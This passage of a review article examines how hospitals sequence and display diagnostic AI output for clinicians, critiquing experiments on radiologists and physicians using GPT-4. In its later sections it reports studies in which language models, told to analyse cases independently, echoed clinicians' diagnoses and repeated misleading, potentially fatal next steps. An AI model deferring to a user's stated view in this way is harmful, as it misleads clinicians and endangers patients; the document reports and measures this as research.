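# Human-in-the-loop deployment of clinical AI: what workflow experiments imply for practice

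## When and how a clinician sees an AI's answer

Diagnostic AI is software that takes one patient's data, such as a scan, a tissue slide or a set of notes, and returns a finding, which may be a flag, a probability or a list of possible diagnoses. This output is called an AI inference. With a human in the loop, a clinician reviews the AI inference and makes or confirms the decision. According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*, hospitals do not let the software decide alone because medical errors are dangerous and the law has not settled who is liable for a machine's mistakes. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) adds an ethical reason, which regulators share, that authority and accountability should stay with the clinician.

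Putting a clinician in the loop requires deciding what the clinician sees and when. A display policy determines which part of an AI inference appears, in what form and for which cases, and a sequencing policy determines whether it appears before, with or after the clinician's own judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied how the sequence affects radiologists. At the time, most research on clinical AI compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using the software.

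### One scan, six arrangements

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of his head. Before a radiologist looks at the images, software analyses them and flags a possible intracranial haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull. In every arrangement below, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and signs the report. The arrangements differ in how much the radiologist knows about the software's finding while forming a view.

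In an AI-first workflow, the software gives its analysis before the clinician does. For example, a radiologist reads "suspected haemorrhage" before opening the images, and so is checking that claim from the first slice onward. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier work in which people in this position decided faster and felt more confident. But the hospital never learns what the radiologist would have concluded without the AI.

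A concurrent workflow shows the scan and the AI's flag on the screen together. The radiologist may study the images before looking at the flag, but nothing enforces that order. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles, calls this simultaneous display "AI-first", while Fogliato and colleagues call it the one-step workflow. It is the most studied workflow, appearing in 67 of the review's 131 interaction sequences, compared with 28 in which the person judged first. Within healthcare, the counts were 14 and 4.

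A clinician-first workflow hides the flag until the radiologist has recorded a provisional decision, such as "no bleed". The flag then appears and the radiologist may revise. The hospital therefore has a record of two independent opinions on the scan from before any revision. However, the radiologist has to reopen a finished analysis, which Fogliato and colleagues liken to picking up a task after an interruption. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, interviewed 12 health professionals about delaying the prediction in this way. Nine thought it might help novices in particular, but three said that in an emergency such as sepsis, a high-risk prediction should reach the clinician at once. The same plausibly applies to a bleed in the skull.

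Whether the two opinions are independent also depends on what the software receives. A chatbot given the clinician's notes can be influenced by the clinician's view, unlike a program that analyses only the images. The transcripts of one trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, suggested that this had happened even though the chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently.

With display on request, the flag stays hidden unless the radiologist asks for it. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma detection, some highly experienced clinicians described turning to AI only when they were still unsure after their own assessment, as they would with a colleague. This saves time, but it doesn't help a radiologist who is wrongly confident that a scan is clear. There is little evidence on such voluntary use. The 2025 review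 found only three interaction sequences in which people could finish the task without asking for the AI's solution.

Showing the AI's inference only on disagreement removes that choice. The radiologist records a decision, the software compares it with the AI inference, and an alert appears if the two differ. If the radiologist wrote "no bleed" and the software flagged one, the radiologist sees the alert and has to reconsider. When no alert appears, the radiologist can infer that the software reached the same result, so if both miss a small bleed, the lack of an alert seems to confirm the error. In a milder version, which Sheng and colleagues found in several existing systems, the software always shows the inference, and a clinician who disagrees can click to see the explanation.

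The last arrangement uses the AI's answer only to reorder the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The man's scan moves to the front. In the strictest version, the radiologist sees no flag and reads the scan like any other, though its place in the queue may reveal that the software moved it. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, tried this for three months at the American health system Geisinger, where software moved head scans from "routine" to "stat" (immediate) if it detected a bleed. The software moved up 94 of 347 routine scans, and radiologists confirmed a bleed in 60 of those. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for scans that were moved up and 512 minutes for those that weren't, a difference that reflects their place in the queue more than any benefit to patients. A scan with a bleed that the software misses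 isn't moved up, and may wait longer while false alarms go ahead of it.

Commercial products often both reorder scans and display the AI's finding. At the hospital in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, radiologists read scans in order of arrival until new software began sending a notification of each suspected bleed to their workstations. The notifications changed the reading order, but they also showed radiologists what the software had found before they read the scan, so the arrangement was effectively AI-first.

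### What a flag is worth

How far a radiologist should trust the flag depends partly on its accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* compared one such system with a consensus reading of 432 emergency head scans. The consensus serves as the reference standard because it is the best available account of which patients had a bleed.

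| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 51 | 39 | 90 |
| AI did not flag the scan | 1 | 341 | 342 |
| Total | 52 | 380 | 432 |

The software detected 51 of the 52 patients with a bleed, a sensitivity of 98.1%, and missed one lesion of 4 by 2 millimetres. It cleared 341 of the 380 patients without a bleed, a specificity of 89.7%. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have a bleed. This was 51 of 90, or 56.7%, so 43% of the flags were false alarms.

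The reason is that most people who have a head scan have no bleed, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. If prevalence is the share of scanned patients who have the condition, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. With those values, 57% of flags would be correct at a prevalence of 6.3%, and 90% at a prevalence of 30.3%. Both prevalences come from a single trauma centre described in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, the lower from emergency patients and the higher from inpatients. The software there was right in 46 of 71 emergency flags (65%) and 127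 of 136 inpatient flags (93%). The same flag was therefore much stronger evidence on the ward than in the emergency department, and a display policy that ignores the setting hides this difference from the radiologist.

Agreement is the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the AI inference. Researchers can compute it without knowing which patients had a bleed, which makes it convenient but also easy to misread. The software was right on 392 of 432 scans, so a radiologist who copied it every time would have 100% agreement and 90.7% accuracy, the share of correct decisions. A radiologist who read every scan correctly would have 100% accuracy but only 90.7% agreement. A third who followed the software into all 40 of its errors and overruled it on 40 scans where it was right would also have 90.7% agreement, but only 81.5% accuracy.

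So a workflow that raises agreement may have made decisions better or worse, and determining which requires a reference standard. Device regulation has a similar distinction. Biswas, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discusses measures of agreement for cases where a new test is compared with something other than a clinical reference standard.

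### Anchoring, automation bias and reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, which can occur on 40 of the scans in the table. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, which can occur on the other 392. Both terms describe outcomes, and anchoring and automation bias are among the psychological explanations for them.

Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first judgment one sees or makes. Automation bias is accepting automated advice despite evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, where a clinician adopts a wrong output (for example, a radiologist reports a bleed that is not there), and errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because the software did not flag it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* describes the bias as most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system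 seems authoritative. A night shift in emergency radiology can easily meet all three conditions.

Researchers often measure the pull of advice on a numerical judgment as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). A weight above zero doesn't prove bias, because a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. On average, people give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Whether a clinician gives an AI's advice too much weight depends on how good the advice is.

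Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates shown. Performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases experts replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after seeing incorrect AI guidance. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more experienced participants relied on the AI less. The experts did no second reading without AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image.

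An AI's display can cause under-reliance, which gets less attention than over-reliance. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* found that, in a mock task of checking filled prescriptions, pharmacists whose AI displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject correctly filled medication that the AI had recommended accepting. Pharmacists whose AI gave no such information tended instead to follow its errors.

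Having radiologists record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's flag may reduce over-reliance, because they have to search the whole scan without a hint and then have their own reading to compare with the flag. But the provisional decision can also become an anchor. A radiologist who has written "no bleed" may look for reasons to stand by it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on sunk costs, the discomfort of contradicting oneself and the habit of seeking confirmation, all of which make people slow to reverse a decision. They also cite a finding that people regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improves the result.

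Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers (not clinicians) either to answer before seeing AI advice or to see the advice first. Each worked through 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with deliberately misleading advice. When the advice was misleading, those who answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was good, the odds ratio for answering first was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), which is compatible with no harm and also with a substantial loss.

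That second result matters for hospitals because clinical software may be right far more often than the advice in the experiment. Half of that advice was wrong, while the software in the table erred on 40 of 432 scans. Its correct inferences outnumbered its errors by almost ten to one, so even a small loss on the correct ones could cancel a large gain on the errors. An experiment on trainee teachers cannot show whether clinicians would do worse when the software is right.

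### What each kind of study measures

Most experiments on sequence and display are reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of past cases with no effect on patients. These studies can measure accuracy, agreement, time and changes of mind under controlled conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same cases, so that readers do not remember them; Rosbach and colleagues allowed two. One missed bleed in 432 scans is too few to show how radiologists respond to the software's misses, so researchers add diseased or difficult cases to the set. The FDA cautions that this enrichment will probably make readers perform differently than they do in ordinary practice.

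Researchers can use formal models to calculate which cases to show clinicians and which to leave to the software alone, based on error rates and assumptions about how clinicians respond. The results are only as reliable as those assumptions. A randomised trial in patient care can measure how a workflow affects diagnoses, delays and health, but may need an impractical number of patients if the disease is rare. Records of routine use show what clinicians do on a busy shift, including how often they ignore the software, but other changes in the hospital can account for part of any difference. Studies of jurors and patients measure blame and trust, which matter when choosing a workflow even where they have little to do with how many bleeds a radiologist finds.

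## The veterinary radiology experiment on who goes first

Fogliato and colleagues tested two sequencing policies on veterinary radiologists doing their usual kind of work. The radiologists worked at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering both policies for its own use, and the patients were dogs. The earlier experiments that the paper reviews used lay people and had mixed results. Answering before seeing the AI marginally improved accuracy in one, made no detectable difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third.

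### The task and the two groups

Every radiologist read the same 40 X-rays in two sessions of 20. For each of 33 findings, they set a slider to its likelihood, answered yes or no to whether it was present, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The slider started at 0% and the other two answers at "no".

The AI tool came from Mars's own business. According to *RapidRead* (2021), which describes its development, the tool was trained on more than 2.5 million X-ray images and reads radiographs of dogs and cats. It averages the output of eight neural networks to give each finding a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reached 0.6, a red triangle flagged the finding beside its name. The concurrent group saw the confidence figures and flags from the start, and the clinician-first group saw them only after entering provisional diagnoses for the image and clicking a button.

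For the reference standard, 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each image independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it. The researchers favoured images on which these radiologists had disagreed, because hard cases make the AI's influence easier to detect. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.44 among the labellers.

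By this standard, only 91 of the 1,320 combinations of image and finding (7%) were positive, and the AI flagged 11%. A radiologist who left every answer on "no" would therefore have been right on 93% of findings and agreed with the AI on 89%. Those two figures are the baselines for any overall percentage from this experiment.

The researchers selected 24 radiologists, and 19 took part, 11 in the concurrent group and 8 in the clinician-first group. They balanced the groups by experience (a median of nine years in both) and by previous work labelling X-rays for AI training. Losing five radiologists may have upset that balance.

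### How much the flag moved diagnoses

Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the concurrent group and 89% in the clinician-first group, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The one-sided p-value was 0.04, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. The groups differed most on findings the AI flagged, which concurrent readers marked as present 71% of the time and clinician-first readers 65% (standard error 3 points for each). For unflagged findings, the rates were 7% and 8%, but there were so many more of these findings that the one-point difference contributed about as much to the overall gap as the six-point difference on flagged findings.

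Comparing flagged with unflagged findings doesn't show what the flag itself does, because flagged findings are more likely to be there. So Fogliato and colleagues looked at what happened around the threshold. A finding with a confidence of 0.61 and one with 0.59 rest on almost the same evidence, but only the first has a red triangle. If positive diagnoses jump at 0.6, the triangle is the likely cause:

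effect of the flag = (rate of positive diagnoses just above 0.6) − (rate just below 0.6).

This is a regression discontinuity design. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) explains that this method assumes outcomes would otherwise change smoothly through the cutoff, and that its results apply only to cases near the cutoff. In this experiment, those cases are findings for which the AI's output was uncertain.

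In the concurrent group, radiologists reported 20% of findings with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.59, and 48% of those between 0.60 and 0.65. The clinician-first group reported 25% and 40%. In a regression on all the findings, the estimated jump was 0.24 in the concurrent group and 0.11 in the clinician-first group, with standard errors of 0.03. The difference between the groups had a p-value below 0.01.

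The clinician-first group's jump of 0.11 is odd, because these readers gave provisional answers before seeing any flag and then changed very few. They added 47 flagged findings they had first left out. The AI's flags covered roughly 1,160 of the group's judgments, so these additions raised positive diagnoses on flagged findings by about 4 percentage points, which cannot explain an 11-point jump unless the changes clustered near the threshold. Part of the jump probably reflects which findings happened to fall on either side of 0.6, or a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Both groups read the same images, so the concurrent group's jump of 0.24 should include that part too. The 13-point difference between the jumps is therefore a better estimate of how much early display added, and the narrow bands on either side of the threshold give the same difference.

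Hospital researchers have used the same design with checks against this kind of artefact. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied an alert sent to a patient's nurse and physician when a risk score reached 65. At that threshold, the alert and the team discussion it prompted were associated with 10.4 percentage points fewer escalations of care, such as transfers to intensive care (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They then repeated the analysis on scores that clinicians had never seen and found no significant jump, which would have suggested a fault in the method. Researchers could run the same test in the dog experiment using the clinician-first group's provisional answers.

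The standard errors of 0.03 also look too small. Fogliato and colleagues were right to group the data by radiologist, because one person's 1,320 judgments are not independent. But *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that such errors are valid when there are many groups, and this experiment had 19. In simulations with a different estimator, *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found that standard tests produced far too many false positives when there were few groups. The calculation also treats the 40 X-rays as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much the jump might change with a different 40.

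Concurrent and clinician-first readers differed more on non-critical findings than on critical ones. The lead radiologist had marked which of the 33 findings were critical, meaning that the animal needed immediate care. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, concurrent readers reported it 76% of the time (standard error 3) and clinician-first readers 65% (4). For critical findings, the rates were 67% (3) and 65% (3). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller for critical findings because radiologists put more effort into them. However, they chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the gaps of 11 and 2 points differ by only 9 points, with a standard error of 6 or 7 if the four figures are independent. It would therefore be risky to conclude that anchoring doesn't affect critical findings.

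The paper attributes the flag's effect to anchoring, but some of the effect could come from the flag drawing attention to abnormalities. Radiologists had 33 boxes to fill in, all preset to "no", and a busy reader could also use the red triangle to see where to look. A radiologist who notices a small abnormality because of the triangle and judges it properly has not given the AI too much weight. Separating anchoring from attention requires knowing whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

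### A second look that changed little

The eight clinician-first readers made 10,560 judgments and revised 70 of them. In 47 of these revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that it had not flagged. The revisions amounted to 5% of the judgments on which the radiologist and the AI had initially disagreed. The radiologists were no more willing to revise their judgments on critical or difficult findings, and they often spent little time on the AI's output.

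Because this group made so few revisions, the AI could have changed its accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction. The experiment had no group working without AI, but the clinician-first group comes close to one, so comparing early with late display is nearly the same as comparing AI help with no help.

When the clinician-first radiologists still disagreed with the AI after revising their answers, they were mostly wrong, measured against the majority vote. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. Because each answer is a yes or a no, exactly one side is right in any disagreement, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of them. This is under-reliance, although a majority vote on images chosen for disagreement is a weak basis for calling an individual radiologist wrong.

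Radiologists requested second opinions on only about 1% of findings, but the pattern differed between groups. When radiologists reported something that the AI had not flagged, concurrent readers requested a second opinion in 11% of cases (standard error 4) and clinician-first readers in 6% (3). For critical findings, the rates were 22% (7) and 9% (6). Fogliato and colleagues take this as evidence that concurrent readers weighed the AI inference more seriously. The difference may have a simpler explanation, because clinician-first readers probably filled in the second-opinion box during their first pass, before they could know that the AI disagreed, and then seldom went back to anything. Some radiologists never requested a second opinion.

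The researchers expected the extra step to take longer but found no difference. Median times per image in the two groups were 152 and 139 seconds, and the means were 189 and 191 seconds. But the standard errors of the means were 22 and 36 seconds, so a real delay of a minute per image could easily have gone undetected. Individual radiologists took from just over one minute to more than six minutes per image.

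Concurrent readers viewed the AI more favorably than clinician-first readers did. They called it useful on 36% of images (standard error 7), compared with 17% (standard error 4) in the clinician-first group (p = 0.11). The gap grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five. On a scale from 1 to 7, concurrent readers rated the AI's contribution to speed at 4.2, and clinician-first readers rated it at 2.5 (p = 0.05). Their ratings for willingness to use such a tool at work were 4.2 and 3.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant complained that a wrong flag is "an extra step to 'ignore'". A hospital that chooses the clinician-first workflow for safety may find that its radiologists come to see the software as a nuisance.

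### When early display pays off

Over all findings, accuracy was 91% in the concurrent group and 90% in the clinician-first group (standard errors of 1 percentage point). Both are below the 93% that a radiologist would have scored by answering "no" throughout, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when so few findings are present. Concurrent readers also agreed with each other more (kappa of 0.55 against 0.49), but sharing a source of advice can increase agreement whether or not the advice is good.

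The paper's most useful figures separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, where the majority vote is most trustworthy. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Concurrent | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: accuracy | 96% (1) | 94% (1) |
| AI right: absent findings reported as present | 4% (1) | 6% (1) |
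| AI right: present findings missed | 11% (2) | 8% (2) |
| AI wrong: accuracy | 62% (2) | 66% (4) |
| AI wrong: absent findings reported as present | 41% (3) | 36% (4) |
| AI wrong: present findings missed | 27% (4) | 25% (7) |

Early display raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues stop there, but the same figures yield a break-even rule. The rule and the calculations that follow are arithmetic on their results, and do not appear in the paper. Let q be the share of findings on which the AI is right, G the accuracy that concurrent display gains on those findings, and L the accuracy that it loses on the rest. If G and L are both positive, concurrent display gives the higher overall accuracy when

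qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L).

With G = 2 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/6, so concurrent display is better if the AI is right on more than two thirds of findings. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, which gives a net gain of 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4, or about 1.6 points. In Yan's experiment on trainee teachers, only half of the advice was good, so the rule would favour answering first, and the results leaned that way too.

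The two-thirds threshold should not be treated as a constant. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, which alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 50% to 83%. Sampling error matters much more. The standard error is about 1.4 points on G and 4.5 on L, so neither is clearly different from zero. If both estimates shift one standard error against concurrent display, the threshold rises to about 93%. If both shift by the same amount in its favor, concurrent display is better at any level of AI accuracy. A hospital can use the formula with estimates of G and L from its own readers, but it shouldn't use the estimates from this experiment.

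Accuracy also treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad. The paper's text describes concurrent readers as performing better when the AI was right, but its table shows that they missed more of the findings that were present, 11% against 8%. Their whole advantage came from raising fewer false alarms on findings the AI had not flagged. On findings it had flagged, they missed slightly more real ones and accepted slightly more false ones. Each of these differences is within about one and a half standard errors of zero. If they are real, showing the AI's output early helped by reassuring readers that a finding was absent when the AI had not flagged it.

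The published rates imply that about 5% of findings were present in the cases where the AI was right. Per 1,000 findings in those cases, present or absent, concurrent display would avoid 19 false alarms and add 1.5 misses. So the clinician-first workflow is better even when the AI is right if one miss does more harm than about 13 false alarms, a ratio that does not seem extreme for a bleed in the skull. Concurrent readers made more errors of both kinds when the AI was wrong, so above that ratio the clinician-first workflow is better at any level of AI accuracy. To apply the rule when misses and false alarms do unequal harm, a hospital would calculate G and L from expected harm instead of accuracy, weighting each type of error by the harm it does.

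### Whether the results carry over to hospitals

The experiment's small size is the first obstacle to the "generalizable and actionable insights" for deploying clinical AI that Fogliato and colleagues promise in their abstract. They estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in agreement with the AI, assuming that radiologists varied by 2 points. They also made many comparisons and set the significance level at 0.1, where most medical research uses 0.05. A few positive results can therefore arise by chance, and because power was low, a real effect that reaches significance will tend to look larger than it is. They acknowledge that the experiment was underpowered for differences in accuracy as small as those they found.

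The radiologists also had less information than they normally use. They had no patient history and saw only one image per case, while a real examination usually has several views. Fogliato and colleagues chose one image because the AI could use only one, and they acknowledge that radiologists with more information might have behaved differently. More information would probably reduce the flag's influence, since the radiologist would have other grounds for a decision. The participants also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and the researchers concede that participants may have paid less attention than at work. Participants had a one-hour orientation and a short comprehension test, which the researchers consider too little preparation for a real deployment.

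The preset "no" is a less obvious problem, and the paper discusses it only in connection with the likelihood slider. About three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%, and nobody can tell how many of those were deliberate. If the AI doesn't flag a finding and the radiologist never considers it, the preset "no" counts as agreement with the AI. Requiring an active answer for every finding would take longer and might change the gap between the workflows.

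The use of dog X-rays may also limit how far the results apply to human radiology. *Equine radiograph classification using deep convolutional neural networks* (2022) notes that dogs vary more in body shape than humans, and that animals are usually X-rayed in small practices, with inconsistent views and conditions. Images that are harder to standardise may leave more room for an AI to sway the reader. Consistent with this, the concurrent group in the Mars experiment reported more of the flagged findings than the other group did (73% against 64%) where radiologists tend to disagree, but there was almost no gap on other findings. Agreement with AI also differs between tasks. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists who read human scans for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones, compared with 71% and 93% for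 the concurrent readers of dog X-rays.

These objections give little reason to doubt that radiologists who have finished a reading are reluctant to reopen it. There were so few revisions that a larger sample would have to look very different to change this conclusion, though radiologists might revise more often when real care is at stake. A hospital that tries a clinician-first workflow can count revisions from the first week, and if there are almost none, the software is adding cost and delay without affecting diagnoses.

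If a red triangle changes what radiologists report at the same level of evidence, whoever sets the cutoff influences diagnoses. The tool's developers chose 0.6 because it improved the accuracy of the software alone. Mars also used that cutoff when radiologists labelled new images to train the AI, so any influence the flags have on radiologists could carry over into the next version's training data.

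### The redesigns and the platform

Fogliato and colleagues would rather modify the concurrent workflow than abandon it, because radiologists preferred it and paid more attention to the AI. One proposal is to require radiologists to write down a reason when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding and the AI's confidence is far from the threshold, much as judges explain departures from sentencing guidelines. Another is to require a second radiologist's opinion in such cases. Both proposals apply only when a radiologist disagrees with the AI, so they would discourage under-reliance more directly than over-reliance, such as accepting a false flag. They also warn that measures that force people to think harder can make them less willing to work with an AI.

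Other suggestions, which the experiment did not test, change what radiologists see and when. Radiologists could assess a few findings at a time, or later return only to those where their assessment differs from the AI's. They could start with the findings for which the AI's output is least certain. A hospital could also vary the cutoff for a flag by type of finding and set it lower where a miss is dangerous.

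The researchers released the experiment's software as open source. Others can use it to load their own images, reference diagnoses and flag thresholds, run either workflow, and record every decision and the time it took. The released version has ten stages of 20 cases each, and the paper reports the first two. Later stages add heat maps over the image, explanations of the AI's failures, and help that appears only on request. A radiology department could use the platform to estimate G and L for its own staff before choosing a workflow, if it has enough readers and enough cases in which the AI is wrong.

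## Other experiments that changed the order

The radiologists who read dog X-rays before seeing the AI's flags revised almost nothing, which suggests that AI contributes little when clinicians work first. Later experiments with other tasks and newer software make that conclusion less certain. Two of them used a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that reads and writes text, and physicians who saw its analysis after writing their own often revised theirs. The order of work can also change what a language model concludes.

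### Seventy physicians and GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026; 2025 preprint titled *From Tool to Teammate*), randomly assigned 70 US physicians to an AI-first or a clinician-first workflow. The 39 residents (still in specialty training) and 31 attendings (fully trained) took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and almost all worked in internal medicine. The researchers customised OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with written instructions and no further training. They hoped a better workflow would fix a problem from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores and physicians using it did worse than GPT-4 alone.

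Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, written case descriptions based on real patients. For each vignette, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the vignette into the system, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their answers. Those in the clinician-first group first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted in both the vignette and their answers. The system returned its own analysis and a synthesis. The synthesis was a table that showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The physician then had to decide whether to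 keep or revise the original answers. The synthesis was optional in the AI-first group.

Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% in the AI-first workflow and 82% in the clinician-first workflow. The AI-first workflow improved on conventional resources by 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and the clinician-first workflow by 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). The 3-point difference between the two workflows was not statistically significant (−1.7 to 7.6). Different parts of the paper report GPT-4's average score alone as 87% and 90%, both higher than the physicians' scores in either workflow.

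The orders differed more on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions (interval 1.1 to 16). They make up only 4 of the 19 points in the overall score, and the groups were almost equal on the rest, which mostly rewards listing evidence. The overall score therefore dilutes the difference that would matter most to a patient. However, 8.9 percentage points is about a third of a point on the four-point scale, the result was one of several secondary outcomes, and the interval comes close to zero.

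In the clinician-first group, seeing the AI's analysis raised the actionable score in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12 (8%). All but one of the 12 fell by a single point. The published changes add up to 102 points gained and 13 lost. The trial did not measure how much the revisions that lowered scores would have harmed patients, and one bad revision can outweigh several good ones. There is no equivalent figure for the AI-first group, because those physicians did not record their own answers before reading the AI's.

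### What the trial could detect

The researchers randomised sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals. The 70 participants could have come from as few as 15 sessions, and randomising so few units makes chance differences between the groups more likely. The groups had 27 and 43 members. One Boston hospital supplied 56% of the AI-first group and 35% of the clinician-first group, and 33% of the AI-first group rarely used generative AI, compared with 16% of the clinician-first group. The statistical model accounted for differences between physicians but not between sessions, so if people in the same session tended to score alike, the published intervals are too narrow.

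No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's own answers before they consulted GPT-4. The clinician-first gain therefore compares the same people before and after, which is precise, but part of the gain could come from looking at the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much. The baseline physicians also knew they could revise later and may have put less effort into their first answers. That effect was probably small, because physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes in the 2024 trial. The AI-first gain compares different people, so it also includes any difference between the groups.

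Everett and colleagues planned for 225 cases, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the orders. They calculated this as if each case were independent, although each physician contributed several. A useful approximation for any such comparison, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, is

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × standard error of the gap.

The published interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the trial could reliably detect a gap of 6.7 points, somewhat smaller than planned. If the true gap were 3 points, a trial this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly five times as many cases, with a proportional increase in physicians. The result is compatible with AI-first being clearly better and with clinician-first being slightly better, so it doesn't establish that the order makes no difference.

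The vignettes favour the AI in one respect, because they already include the history, examination and test results. In practice, a clinician has to gather this information before an AI can analyse it.

### The AI anchors on the clinician

In the clinician-first group, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it had, Everett and colleagues compared 29 encounters from each group on the same two vignettes. GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of encounters when it was not given the physician's answers and 48% when it was. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 24% of encounters without the answers and 52% with them.

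A physician whose three diagnoses all appear in the AI's analysis will naturally take this as confirmation, when the AI may only be repeating them. The physician also loses the main benefit of a second opinion, a diagnosis that nobody had considered. This also makes the two orders harder to compare, because the clinician-first group may have received worse advice. Some of the AI-first advantage on actionable decisions could come from the AI anchoring on physicians' diagnoses rather than from how physicians think.

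Fifty-eight encounters on two vignettes are limited evidence, but Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, repeatedly on the trial's vignettes with and without the answers physicians had given. The share of runs in which at least three of its diagnoses matched the physician's rose from 8% without those answers to 79% with them.

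Their main experiment used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, the newest from late 2025. Each model analysed each case without notes, then with notes that listed the correct diagnosis among several, and then with misleading notes that omitted it and proposed next steps an inexperienced doctor might choose. Notes with the correct diagnosis made the models list it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though much of that may be copying. Misleading notes made them list it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and one configuration of Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost none, so the overlap in the GPT-4 trial may overstate how far newer models would be swayed.

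The models also repeated misleading steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Stating doubt.** They added a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes, told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, or did both. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each version recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy also improved, though the statistical comparison was less clear for two of the three versions. The benefit of good notes remained. However, GPT-5 repeated potentially fatal steps about as often as before, and one version of the remedy made this worse.
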